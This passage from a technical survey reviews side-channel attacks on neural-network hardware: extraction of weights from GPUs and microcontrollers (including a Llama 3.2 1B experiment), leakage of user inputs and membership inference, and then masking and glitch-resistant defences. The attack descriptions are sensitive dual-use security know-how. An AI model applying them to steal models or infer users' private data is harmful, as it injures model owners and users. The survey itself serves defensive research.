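The second improvement deals with the sign ambiguity that arises when no input is negative, which affects every layer of VGG-11 after the first. The attacker can resolve it by checking the next layer, where wrong signs lead to wrong activations and noticeably lower correlations. In the small network, the ambiguity affected only the last layer, so there was no next layer to check. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the copy consistently got one class wrong. A few labelled pictures were enough to detect this,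 and reversing the signs for that class fixed it.

### Why wrong weights do so little damage

Batina and colleagues had already noticed that slightly wrong weights hardly affect accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues traced the errors by changing one weight in the fourth convolutional layer of the small network to the next representable number and comparing the running sums with the original ones. Within a few further additions, rounding had made more than 80% of the sums identical again. The same rounding also makes weights harder for an attacker to recover.

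ReLU removes more errors, because it turns every negative sum into zero, whether the sum is right or wrong. Operations that combine several values, such as convolutions and max pooling (which keeps the largest of a group of neighbouring activations), increase the share of wrong values again. In the working copies, the two effects evidently balanced well enough. But an attacker who wants the exact weights can't expect a later failure to reveal a small mistake, because the mistake has so little effect on later sums. Going back to try the second-best candidate probably won't help either.

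An approximate copy is also useful for attacking the original. Qaiss and colleagues used their copies of the small network to compute adversarial examples, changing each colour value by at most 5 parts in 255. Pictures altered using the copy from 5,000 traces fooled the original about as often as pictures altered using its exact weights. Pictures altered using a substitute network, trained from scratch on the same picture collection, fooled it less often.

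Even an extraction that fails halfway can save an attacker some work. The attacker can tell where it fails because the best candidate's lead over the others shrinks, and can then keep the layers up to that point and train the rest. For all three networks, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The attacker in this test had up to 50,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, the collection the networks were designed for. An attacker without suitable training data would benefit less.

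### Measurements on real graphics processors

Noise makes all of this harder. When Qaiss and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits to the simulated counts, making a working copy of the small network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. At 8 bits it took about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough. To find out how much noise a real attacker would face, they looked at one of the most ambitious physical attacks so far.

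In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked graphics processors (GPUs) on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices. A GPU is a difficult target because it runs many calculations at once and their timing can vary. The researchers removed the heatsinks, held an electromagnetic probe near capacitors in the power supply, and used the compiled program to work out the order in which the chip adds up the products. They also ran weights of their own choosing on an identical board to find when each weight leaks.

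On the older board, the Jetson Nano, they targeted 16-bit floating-point weights in EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers, although their detailed results cover individual weights and biases. Some parameters took up to 20 million traces. Recording took ten days and aligning the traces another day or two. The computer then needed about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years. An attacker could divide the work among many machines, and the researchers think a well-funded company or a state could afford to extract a full network.

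However, the experiment was easier than a real theft in three respects. The network had random weights, the inputs were random, and, according to Qaiss and colleagues, the attackers used the true values of all earlier weights to recover each new one. Mistakes therefore could not accumulate. Three of these colleagues (Horvath, Batina and Yarom) also worked on BarraCUDA, so they are well placed to know this.

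They reproduced these conditions in their simulation with 12.24 million traces and adjusted the noise until the results were consistent with the physical ones. The noise needed a standard deviation of 850 bits, for a register that can change by at most 16 bits. At that noise level, the attack recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer bit for bit, and 76.39% of 288 weights in the second. They then removed the attacker's advantages by using a trained EfficientNet-B0 and suitable pictures, and by making the attacker rely on the weights already recovered. Exact recovery fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. They conclude that extracting the whole network would fail even with considerably less noise.

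A rough calculation suggests why the first layer was difficult. If the 16 bits changed at random, their count would have a standard deviation of 2, so the true weight's correlation would be about 2/850, or 0.0024. Chance correlations with 12.24 million traces are about 0.0003. The true weight should therefore stand out from unrelated candidates, but a neighbouring weight that predicts almost the same counts would have almost the same correlation. Many of the wrong first-layer weights were probably close to the right ones. Counting only exact matches is a strict test, and the researchers don't report how well a copy with this first layer would work.

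The 850-bit figure is also specific to one GPU and one measurement set-up. Small microcontrollers leak far more clearly. On the chip that Fillo and colleagues attacked, the Hamming weight of a product explained more than half of the variation in power at the moments when the leak was strongest. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think small networks on such chips are safe.

### Integer weights and tensor cores

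Many devices convert a trained network to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Qaiss and colleagues suspect that integer networks are easier to extract but leave the question open. The suspicion is reasonable because integer addition in a wide register involves no rounding, so two neighbouring weights always lead to different sums unless the input is zero. Each weight also has only 256 candidates, compared with the roughly 35,000 16-bit floating-point numbers between −5 and 5. The loss of variety in deep layers would remain, however.

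The second BarraCUDA experiment fits this view. It extracted 8-bit weights from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, using about 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million, after one day of recording. The comparison is loose because the two boards have different chips and clock speeds.

Integer arithmetic on the Orin Nano complicates the attack because one instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the running sum. If all four inputs are non-zero, the attacker has to guess four weights together, from 2³² or about 4.3 billion combinations. In the first layer, the attacker can set three inputs to zero and recover one weight at a time. In deeper layers, they would have to find pictures that produce zeros in the right places. ReLU makes zeros common, but the team did not test whether this works in practice.

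Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern GPUs. On a Jetson Orin Nano they recovered all 288 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. Their main improvement was a better leakage model. Threads on an Nvidia GPU run in groups of 32, and in this case one instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs. Earlier attacks had predicted the bit changes in one register and treated the other 15 as noise. The new model adds up the predicted changes in all 16:

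predicted power = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where HDᵢ is the Hamming distance between the old and new running sums for the i-th input. This turns some of the parallel activity into signal.

A convolutional layer applies each weight many times in one inference, and the team also used this repetition. They added up the measurements from several of these moments, squared the total, and correlated it with the combined predictions. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the right candidate first after just over 10,000 traces. Using a single moment took 100,000 or more traces per weight on average.

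The same team tried a much larger target, Llama 3.2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters, running on an Nvidia RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. An antenna one metre away picked up the card's radio emission through a pane of glass. They looked for one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer, and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. From 2 million traces, they obtained 5,106 ranked candidates for each weight. The correct candidate ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

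That is far better than chance, so information about the weights reaches the antenna, but it is far from enough to extract them. The researchers describe the practical use as limited. An attacker also can't normally set selected inputs to zero, because a language model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers. However, the researchers point out that many companies start from a public model and adjust only a small set of additional weights, so an attacker would need to recover only those.

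### The architecture

All the extraction attacks above assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Some of it is visible in a trace without any statistics. In a recording of a two-layer network from the BarraCUDA experiments, the layers are clearly separate, and the signal drops almost to zero between the stages of each layer. Horvath and colleagues could also see how many tokens, or pieces of text, the language model had generated, because each one takes a full pass through the network. Sanjaya and colleagues describe a more systematic method, in which the attacker records known networks to build a library of power patterns for different layer types and settings.

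An attacker also has to know how the hardware divides up the work, because this determines which values change together. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these hardware settings. They used FINN, an open-source tool that converts a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA, to build eight versions of one digit classifier. The versions differed in the number of parallel processing units (four options) and in whether the numbers had 4 or 6 bits. A sensor circuit on the same FPGA recorded 800 traces of each version as the classifier processed random inputs.

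The researchers compressed each trace to its main patterns of variation and trained a simple classifier on four fifths of the data. It identified the settings in the remaining traces with over 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces eliminated the errors, and collecting and classifying them took less than half a second. The attacker didn't need to know the inputs, but did know the network and all eight possible versions. The experiment therefore shows that power consumption can distinguish between designs on a short list. Reconstructing an unknown architecture layer by layer would be much harder.

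### The user's input

Recovering inputs puts the user of the device at risk, rather than the company that trained the network. The attacker usually can't repeat a measurement thousands of times, because a user may take a given picture only once. But the attacker may not need the picture itself, since learning that a medical scanner has just classified an image as a tumour would be a serious breach of privacy.

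Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tested whether one electromagnetic trace reveals what kind of picture a network is processing. They ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on an FPGA, recorded the chip's emissions for 10,000 pictures, and trained a second network to predict the class from the trace. On the 10% of traces not used for training or validation, its predictions were correct 43.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

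The result depended strongly on how much of the work the circuit did in parallel. The most parallel version processed about 3,144 pictures per second and leaked the class in 50.2% of cases. A slower version, which spread the calculations over more clock cycles, processed 241 pictures per second and leaked the class in 26.6%. This is the reverse of the usual finding for weights, where parallel operation protects the chip. A classifier that uses the whole trace may benefit when many circuits process the same picture at once. The researchers also had to move the probe for the slowest version, so some of the difference may come from weaker reception.

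Their attack did not transfer between circuit designs. After training on one version of the circuit, the second network performed close to chance on the others, even though they all implemented the same classifier. An attacker would therefore need to know the exact circuit and have a copy of it to train on.

Etim and colleagues went beyond the input's class and reconstructed 224 × 224 pixel colour images from the readings of a sensor on a shared FPGA. Earlier attacks with such sensors had recovered only small grey images. But the victim's circuit ran only the first convolutional layer, in conditions that favoured the measurement, and the attackers' software enlarged and coloured the result. Some of the detail in the final images was therefore plausibly guessed rather than measured.

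### Who was in the training data

Membership inference works because networks tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on. The usual methods detect this from the network's output, which many small devices don't reveal in full. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, October 2026) showed that an attacker can use power traces instead.

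The attacker wants to know whether a specific picture was used to train the victim's network. They already have the picture and its correct label, as well as similar pictures, the network's architecture and a microcontroller identical to the victim's. They train four networks of their own, run them on this microcontroller, and record traces for pictures inside and outside the networks' training sets. They then train a classifier on these traces to recognise training examples. Finally, they feed the picture in question to the victim's device, average five measurements, and apply the classifier.

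The researchers scored the attack by how often it ranked a random training example above a random example from outside the training set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.907, for a fully connected network on CINIC-10, a collection similar to CIFAR-10. An attack that read the same network's exact output probabilities scored 0.945. Most of the information came from the end of the inference, where the chip picks the class with the highest score, and that stage alone gave 0.873.

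This network had memorised its training data to an unusual degree. It classified 93.9% of its 2,000 training pictures correctly but only 19% of new ones. Anyone who could see its answers could therefore guess "training example" whenever the answer was right and be correct about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the power attack. On only the pictures that the network had classified correctly, the power attack's score fell from 0.907 to 0.685, so much of what it detected was whether the answer was right.

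Networks that generalise better leaked much less. A similar network for handwritten digits, also trained on 2,000 images, classified 92% of new images correctly and scored 0.62. With 5,000 training images, the score fell to 0.57. Even at 0.62, an attacker could learn little about any one person. With a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only 1% of images outside the training set, the attack identified 1.4% of the training images, compared with nearly 20% for the CINIC-10 network.

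## How splitting a value into random shares blocks the analysis

Correlation power analysis works because a chip that multiplies the same input by the same weight always gets the same product. With masking, the chip draws new random shares for every inference and recombines them only at the end, so the intermediate values can't be predicted from the input and the weight alone.

### Sharing a number

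In arithmetic masking, the shares of a number x add up to x modulo a fixed number L:

x = x₀ + x₁ mod L

"Modulo L" means that only the remainder after division by L counts. With L = 256, an 8-bit register does this automatically, because it drops any carry beyond the eighth bit. To create the shares, the chip draws x₁ at random from 0 to L − 1 and computes x₀ = x − x₁ mod L. Boolean masking uses the bitwise exclusive-or instead of addition:

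x = x₀ ⊕ x₁

With 8-bit numbers, the weight 6 could have these shares:

| Random share x₁ | x₀ in arithmetic masking | x₀ in Boolean masking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62 | 206 |
| 77 | 185 | 75 |

Neither share alone reveals anything about x. The proof takes two lines:

- The chip draws x₁ uniformly, so each of the L possible values has probability 1/L, whatever x is.
- For any value v, x₀ equals v exactly when x₁ equals x − v mod L (or x ⊕ v in Boolean masking), and this also has probability 1/L, whatever x is.

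With more than two shares, the chip draws all but one at random and computes the last from x and the others. An attacker who is missing just one share still learns nothing about x.

The proof works only for a finite range of numbers that wraps around at the end, such as the integers modulo L, so it doesn't apply to floating-point numbers. Adding a large random mask to a small floating-point weight would also round away part of the weight.

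The shares have to change between inferences. If the chip always used 62 and 200 for the weight 6, each share would be a fixed secret, and the attacker could recover both with correlation power analysis and add them. The masked networks of Athanasiou and colleagues therefore refresh the shares of their parameters at every inference. Subtracting a random number from one share and adding it to the other gives new shares of the same weight without recombining the old ones.

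### Adding and multiplying shares

The chip can perform some operations on each share separately. To add two shared numbers in arithmetic masking, it computes x₀ + y₀ and x₁ + y₁, which sum to x + y. To multiply a shared weight by a known input, it multiplies each share by that input. For the weight 6 with shares 62 and 200, an input of 7 gives 178 and 120 modulo 256. These add up to 298, which is 42 modulo 256. Neither operation combines the two shares of a value or needs new random numbers.

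Operations of this kind are linear, but which operations are linear depends on the type of sharing. For Boolean shares, exclusive-or is linear but addition isn't, because each carry depends on several bits at once. A network needs both ordinary sums and operations on single bits, such as checking the sign of a number for ReLU. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent describe the same difficulty in cryptography in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares*. A designer can convert between the two types of shares or carry out additions on Boolean shares, but both options require a lot of computation.

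Multiplying two shared numbers produces four terms:

xy = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁

The two middle terms, x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, are cross terms, which combine a share of x with a share of y. The chip has to distribute the four terms over two output shares, and the obvious ways to do this leak. For single bits, multiplication is the logical AND and addition is exclusive-or. If one output share is x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁, it equals x₀ AND y. That is always 0 when y is 0, but it is 1 half the time when y is 1, so its average reveals y. Adding the two cross terms together also leaks, because the result is always 0 when x and y are both 0, but is 0 or 1 equally often when both are 1.

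The remedy is a fresh random bit. Gross, Mangard and Korak (2016), in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*, describe a hardware design called domain-oriented masking. It assigns x₀ and y₀ to one domain and x₁ and y₁ to another, and lets nothing cross between them without a random mask. Its AND gate works in three steps:

1. **Calculate.** The gate computes all four products.
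2. **Reshare.** It adds the same fresh random bit r to both cross terms and stores the results in registers.
3. **Compress.** Each domain adds one of the stored terms to its own product:

z₀ = x₀y₀ ⊕ (x₀y₁ ⊕ r)

z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ (x₁y₀ ⊕ r)

Suppose x = 1 has the shares 1 and 0, y = 1 has the shares 0 and 1, and r = 1. Of the four products, only x₀y₁ is 1. Resharing turns the cross terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀ into 0 and 1. The output shares are then 0 and 1, and their exclusive-or is 1, the correct result.

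The random bit makes each output share uniform, and it cancels when the shares are recombined because it appears in both. The products inside the gate are not uniform, since x₀y₁ is 1 only a quarter of the time. But that probability is the same for all values of x and y, so the product reveals nothing about them. An intermediate value can be non-uniform as long as its distribution doesn't depend on a secret.

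The gate is safe only if x and y have independent shares. If it received the same two shares for both inputs, it would compute x₀x₁. That product is always 0 when x is 1, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when x is 0.

Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) used this gate in *ModuloNET* to build the masked activation function and the final classification step of a binarised network. They chose it partly because it needs only two shares.

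### What two shares still leak

The order of a masking scheme is the number of intermediate values an attacker may combine without learning the secret. Two shares give first-order protection at best, because the two together determine the secret. An attacker doesn't have to read both shares exactly, either. Suppose that a chip handles a mask bit m and the masked bit b ⊕ m at the same moment, and that its power depends on how many of the two are 1:

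| Secret b | Mask m | b ⊕ m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum averages 1 for both values of b, so a first-order attack, which compares average power or correlates predictions with the raw samples, can't reveal b. More traces don't help, because the averages are the same. But the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, is 1 when b is 0 and 0 when b is 1.

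A second-order attack exploits this difference. The attacker subtracts the average from every sample, squares the result, and runs the usual analysis on the squared values. If the chip handles the two shares at different moments, the attacker multiplies the two centred samples instead. In this example, the product is +1/4 when b is 0 and −1/4 when b is 1. The attacker may have to search for the right pair of moments, and a trace with 24,400 samples, like those of Fillo and colleagues, contains almost 300 million pairs.

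Masking protects a chip by making noise a bigger problem for the attacker. Without noise, two shares would be useless here, because a single trace would reveal b. A sum of 1 means that b is 1, and a sum of 0 or 2 means that b is 0.

Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measured in units of one bit's effect on the power. To read an unmasked bit, the attacker compares two averages that differ by 1. The noise in such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so the number required grows in proportion to σ². After squaring, the averages still differ by 1, but the noise in each squared sample now has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ². The number of traces therefore grows in proportion to σ⁴. These are the approximate numbers needed for each value of b to make the difference five times its standard error:

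| Noise σ | Unmasked | Two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

With d shares, the attacker has to combine d noisy measurements, and their noise multiplies. The number of traces needed then grows roughly as (σ²)ᵈ, where σ² is the noise variance.

Two shares will therefore protect some chips much better than others. On the microcontroller that Fillo and colleagues attacked, the noise was only two to three times the effect of one bit on the power at the moments when leakage was strongest. By the same calculation, an attack on two shares would need ten to twenty times as many power measurements. In the parallel network that Dubey and colleagues attacked on an FPGA, the targeted weights explained only about 0.04% of the variation in power, so the increase should be far larger.

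*Prouff & Rivain's Security Proof of Masking, Revisited* simulates this effect with shares that each leak their Hamming weight plus noise. When there is enough noise, each additional share reduces the information in a trace by about the same factor, so security grows exponentially with the number of shares. The computation and randomness needed grow more slowly. An AND gate of order d in the design of Gross and colleagues uses d + 1 shares, (d + 1)² products and d(d + 1)/2 fresh random bits, which is one random bit at first order, three at second and six at third.

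*Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (Faust, Grosso and colleagues, 2018) sets out two conditions for the exponential growth. The shares must leak independently, ideally with each power sample depending on only one share, and the leakage must be noisy enough. The noise condition becomes harder to meet as the number of shares grows, because a masked multiplication uses every share several times and an attacker can average the repeated leaks to reduce the noise. Independence is the harder condition for a circuit designer to meet, because real circuits can mix shares that look separate in the equations.

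### Probes and glitches

A proof of security needs a precise description of the attacker. *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) proposed the probing model, in which the attacker reads the exact values on up to t wires of the circuit. The attacker chooses the wires before each run and can change them between runs. The circuit is secure if a program with no access to its internal wires could generate fake readings with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Anything the attacker could work out from the real readings could then also be worked out from the fake ones, so the real readings reveal no secret.

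Ishai and colleagues showed how to turn any circuit with n gates into one that resists t probes and whose size grows in proportion to nt². Their original construction used 2t + 1 shares, but later versions need only t + 1.

An attacker in the probing model reads a few exact values, whereas someone with an oscilloscope gets a noisy mixture of everything on the chip. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent credit Duc and others with proving that security in the probing model carries over to a model in which every value leaks with noise. The number of probes corresponds to the order of the attack.

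The original model also assumes that each wire takes one value per clock cycle. For two shares, the AND gate of Ishai and colleagues computes one of its outputs as

z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ ((r ⊕ x₀y₁) ⊕ x₁y₀)

The brackets matter because the sum of the cross terms leaks unless r is already part of it. A processor carries out the steps in program order. In a circuit, however, signals travel along paths of different lengths, and r may arrive last. The gate then briefly outputs the sum without r before settling on the correct value. This temporary change, called a glitch, consumes power like any other change.

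Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen (2006), in *Threshold Implementations Against Side-Channel Attacks and Glitches*, worked through an example. They took a typical masked AND gate made of four AND gates and four exclusive-or gates, and counted how many of these a glitch on one share of x would disturb:

| Shares of y | Secret y | AND gates disturbed | Exclusive-or gates disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
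| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The glitch disturbs an average of 2 gates when y is 0 and 2.5 when y is 1. Average power therefore depends on y, and a first-order attack can detect this, even though no wire settles on a value that reveals y.

Faust and colleagues included such effects in their robust probing model. A glitch-extended probe on a wire reveals the wire's value and every value it depends on, back to the last registers. The model is deliberately pessimistic because it covers every order in which the signals might arrive.

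The register in the domain-oriented gate stops a glitch-extended probe on z₀ from revealing both y₀ and y₁, and therefore y. With the register in place, the probe reveals x₀, y₀ and the stored value x₀y₁ ⊕ r, which looks random because the probe doesn't reveal r. A probe just before the register does reveal r, along with x₀ and y₁, but x₀ and y₁ are single shares of different secrets, so they reveal neither x nor y.

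The model also has transition probes, which reveal two successive values of a register and correspond to the Hamming distance leakage that attackers already use. If a chip overwrites the Boolean share x₀ with x₁, the number of bits that change is the Hamming weight of x₀ ⊕ x₁. Since x₀ ⊕ x₁ = x, this leaks information about the secret even though each share is random on its own. A third kind of probe covers electrical coupling between neighbouring wires, which Faust and colleagues considered the most speculative of the three effects.

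Recent work casts doubt on whether registers stop glitches completely. Reefat, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch Propagation through Flip-Flops Endangers Masking Schemes*, simulated the gates transistor by transistor in a 65-nanometre technology. While the clock signal was low, a 1.2-volt glitch at a register's input disturbed its output by about 500 microvolts. The domain-oriented AND gate had a first-order leak around the clock edges, which grew when the researchers lowered the supply voltage from 1.1 to 0.7 volts.

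The researchers estimate that averaging 2,400 traces would compensate for the 2,400-fold weakening. That seems too low for a chip with ordinary measurement noise, because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of traces, so a signal 2,400 times weaker takes about 5.8 million times as many. The simulation had no noise, and it didn't cover FPGAs, where the researchers expect other leaks to matter more. But it does show that a security proof that assumes perfect registers doesn't prove the physical chip is secure.

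### Threshold implementations

Nikova and colleagues proposed a different solution to glitches, which doesn't need a register in the middle of the gate. Their threshold implementation splits each input of an AND gate into three shares:

z₁ = x₂y₂ ⊕ x₂y₃ ⊕ x₃y₂

z₂ = x₃y₃ ⊕ x₁y₃ ⊕ x₃y₁

z₃ = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁

Each output share depends on only two of the three shares of each input, a property called non-completeness. The circuit for z₁ has no connection to x₁ or y₁, so its power can't depend on x or y, even when its signals glitch. The same is true of the other two circuits. The average power of the whole gate is the sum of the three circuits' averages, so it doesn't depend on the secrets.

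The disadvantage is the extra share, since multiplying s variables in this way takes at least s + 1 shares. Designers therefore usually break complicated functions into simple stages with registers between them.

The gate also needs no fresh random bits, but its output shares are unevenly distributed. When x and y are both 0, there are 16 equally likely ways to share them. Across these 16 cases, a proper sharing of 0 would produce 000, 011, 101 and 110 four times each, but the gate produces 000 seven times and the others three times each. This is a problem for the next gate, whose proof assumes that its inputs have properly random shares.

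In 2008, Nikova, Rijmen and Schläffer proved in *Secure Hardware Implementation of Non-Linear Functions in the Presence of Glitches* that no three-share AND gate can be correct, non-complete and uniform at once. To get around this, a designer can add fresh random bits after the gate or choose a different function. The researchers found uniform three-share circuits for every function of three bits that multiplies at most two of them at a time. One example is xy ⊕ z, where the shares of z make the output uniform, as fresh random bits would.

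Even with the third share, the guarantee covers only average power. Vaudenay later pointed out that it doesn't cover attacks that average the squares of the samples, or cascades of such circuits. A three-share threshold implementation is therefore still a first-order defence.

### When safe gadgets leak together

A masked network consists of many gadgets, which are small circuits or routines that each perform one operation on shares. Proving a whole network secure all at once is impractical, so designers prove each gadget secure and then connect them. But two gadgets that are secure on their own can leak when one uses the output of the other.

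Athanasiou and colleagues explain this with two gadgets that add shared numbers modulo L. One adds the shares directly, and the other first refreshes the shares of x with a random number r:

| Plain addition | Refreshed addition |
|---|---|
| | w₀ = x₀ − r |
| | w₁ = x₁ + r |
| z₀ = x₀ + y₀ | z₀ = w₀ + y₀ |
| z₁ = x₁ + y₁ | z₁ = w₁ + y₁ |

Both give the right sum, and both are safe against one probe, because no value in either gadget combines two shares of the same number. Now suppose that a later gadget takes x, y and z as inputs and computes z − y + x in this way:

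u₀ = z₀ − y₀ + x₁

u₁ = z₁ − y₁ + x₀

This gadget also uses only one share of each input at a time, so it would be safe if the three inputs had independent shares, but the plain addition makes their shares dependent. Since z₀ is x₀ + y₀, subtracting y₀ from it leaves x₀, and adding x₁ gives the secret x, which a single probe on the chip can read.

For example, let x be 6 with shares 62 and 200, and y be 5 with shares 100 and 161. The plain addition gives z₀ = 162. The later gadget computes 162 − 100 + 200 = 262, which is 6 modulo 256. After the refreshed addition with r = 30, z₀ is 132, and the later gadget computes 232 instead. This is x − r, which is uniform because the attacker doesn't know r. (In the example that Athanasiou and colleagues give, the later gadget combines only z₀ and x₁. That pair alone doesn't reveal x, since y₀ still hides x₀, so the leak also requires y₀.)

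The plain addition satisfies non-interference, which for first-order masking means that a simulator can imitate any single value in the gadget from at most one share of each input. The refreshed addition satisfies strong non-interference, which Barthe, Belaïd and colleagues introduced in *Strong Non-Interference and Type-Directed Higher-Order Masking*. This property requires that the simulator can imitate an output share without any input shares. The plain addition fails this test because z₀ depends on x₀ and y₀. In the refreshed addition, r makes z₀ uniform whatever the input shares are.

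At higher orders, the simulator may use one share of each input for every probe inside the gadget, but none for probes on its outputs. An attacker who reads an output therefore learns nothing about the input shares, and designers can connect such gadgets safely. Athanasiou and colleagues proved this property for all the gadgets in their masked networks, so they could chain layers without a new proof for each network. Each use of a gadget requires at least one fresh random number.

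Their proofs cover software and leave out glitches. In hardware, Faust and colleagues note that a designer can't simply check for glitches and for safe connections separately. For example, suppose a domain-oriented AND gate computes z = xy, and its output goes straight into a second gate that multiplies z by x. The second gate must compute the cross term z₀x₁. The random bit r makes z₀ uniform once it has settled, so this product would be harmless if the chip stored z₀ first. But without a register between the gates, a glitch-extended probe on the product reveals both x₀, through z₀, and x₁, which together give x. A register at the output of the first gate prevents this but adds a clock cycle.

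Faust and colleagues proved that, for any number of shares, a two-cycle version of the multiplication by Ishai and colleagues resists glitches and stays secure when connected to other gadgets. This version has registers after the resharing step and at the outputs. A follow-up, *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, reported security flaws in the higher-order versions of threshold implementations and domain-oriented masking. Some flaws were in the gadgets themselves, and others appeared only when designers combined gadgets. *ModuloNET* and the masked networks of Athanasiou and colleagues use two shares, so they are designed only for first-order security.

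## Masking the weighted sums

Weighted sums suit arithmetic masking because they consist only of additions and multiplications. Take a neuron with the weights 3 and −2 and the inputs 50 and 20. Its sum is 3 × 50 − 2 × 20 = 110. To compute this on shares modulo 256, the chip draws a random mask for each input, say 200 and 77, and subtracts the mask from the input:

| | First input | Second input | Weighted sum modulo 256 |
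|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 110 |
| Masked input | 106 | 199 | 176 |
| Mask | 200 | 77 | 190 |

The chip applies the weights to the masked inputs and to the masks separately. For the masked inputs, 3 × 106 − 2 × 199 is −80, which is 176 modulo 256. For the masks, 3 × 200 − 2 × 77 is 446, which is 190 modulo 256. The two results add up to 366, which is 110 modulo 256.

Negative sums work the same way if the chip treats the numbers from 128 to 255 as −128 to −1, the usual two's complement convention. A true sum of −40 would come out as 216. The result is correct as long as the true sum lies between −128 and 127, so real designs use wider numbers and a larger modulus. The chip passes both share sums to a masked activation function without adding them together, since adding them would expose the neuron's result.

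Dubey and colleagues built MaskedNet to protect the binarised network they had attacked. It gives each of the 784 pixels a fresh mask in every inference and runs the adder tree twice, once for the masks and once for the masked pixels. Their later design, ModuloNET, gives each share its own adder so that both sums run at the same time.

From the second layer onwards, the inputs are activations, which are single bits in a binarised network. Multiplying an activation by a weight either flips the bit or leaves it unchanged. Flipping one of two Boolean shares flips the bit they represent, so MaskedNet combines the weight with only one share. It then converts the result to arithmetic shares for the adder tree.

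### Sharing the weights as well

The example above splits only the inputs into shares and leaves the weights 3 and −2 unmasked. MaskedNet and ModuloNET do the same, even though the weights are what they have to protect. Masking the inputs is enough to block correlation power analysis, because the attacker knows the pixel but not the masked pixel that the chip multiplies by the weight.

However, the weight itself remains exposed. The chip reads the same weight from memory in every inference, so in a profiled attack the attacker could average out the noise over many traces of that step. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that template attacks could exploit the unmasked weights in ModuloNET, but exclude such attacks from their threat model. Their security proof also assumes that the attacker can't probe the circuit that first combines the pixel, the mask and the weight.

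Weights with more than one bit would leak in another way. If u is a uniform share, 3u modulo 256 is also uniform, but −2u is always even, so its lowest bit is always 0 and its Hamming weight averages 3.5 instead of 4. This difference doesn't vary with the known input, so ordinary correlation power analysis would miss it, but a profiled attack might detect it. Binarised networks avoid the problem because multiplying by +1 or −1 keeps a uniform share uniform.

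Athanasiou and colleagues split both the inputs and the weights into shares. No single value in the computation then depends on a weight, so profiling the chip doesn't help an attacker who examines one value at a time. However, the chip has to multiply two shared numbers at every step, which involves cross terms and fresh randomness.

### The sign of a masked number

The subtraction of the masks hides the inputs only because it wraps around at 256. Ordinary network hardware avoids wrapping by making its registers wide enough for the largest possible result. When Dubey and colleagues built MaskedNet on such hardware, they found that this breaks the masking. Subtracting an 8-bit mask r from an 8-bit pixel a gives a number between −255 and 255, which needs a ninth bit for the sign. The result is negative whenever r is larger than a. For a uniform mask, the probability of this is

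P(a − r < 0) = (255 − a)/256

The sign therefore depends on the pixel. The attacker usually knows the pixel already, but the sign also reveals the weight, because a weight of −1 turns a − r into r − a:

| Pixel | Chance of a negative result with weight +1 | With weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 78% |
| 40 | 84% | 16% |

The weight is +1 if the result tends to be negative for dark pixels, and −1 if it tends to be negative for bright ones. The other eight bits of a − r don't have this problem, because they equal a − r modulo 256 and are uniform for every pixel.

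Changing how the chip applies the mask doesn't help. If it adds the mask instead of subtracting it, the ninth bit is a carry, which leaks the pixel value a because it is 1 with probability a/256. If the chip instead drew the mask uniformly from a − 127 to a + 128, the masked pixel would be uniform between −128 and 127, but the mask would be centred on the pixel and would leak it.

In MaskedNet's hidden layers, the masks hide even less. The circuit adds the activations in pairs, which gives −2, 0 or 2, and then subtracts a random number between −2 and 1. The result is negative in three out of four cases when the pair sums to −2, in one out of four when it sums to 0, and never when it sums to 2.

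### Balancing the sign logic

Dubey and colleagues kept the ordinary subtraction and tried to make the sign bit consume the same power whether it is 0 or 1. This approach, called hiding, makes power consumption depend less on the data without splitting values into shares. They used wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL), a circuit style in which each gate has a partner that computes the opposite bit. The circuit resets both outputs to 0 before every calculation, and then exactly one of them rises to 1, whatever the data.

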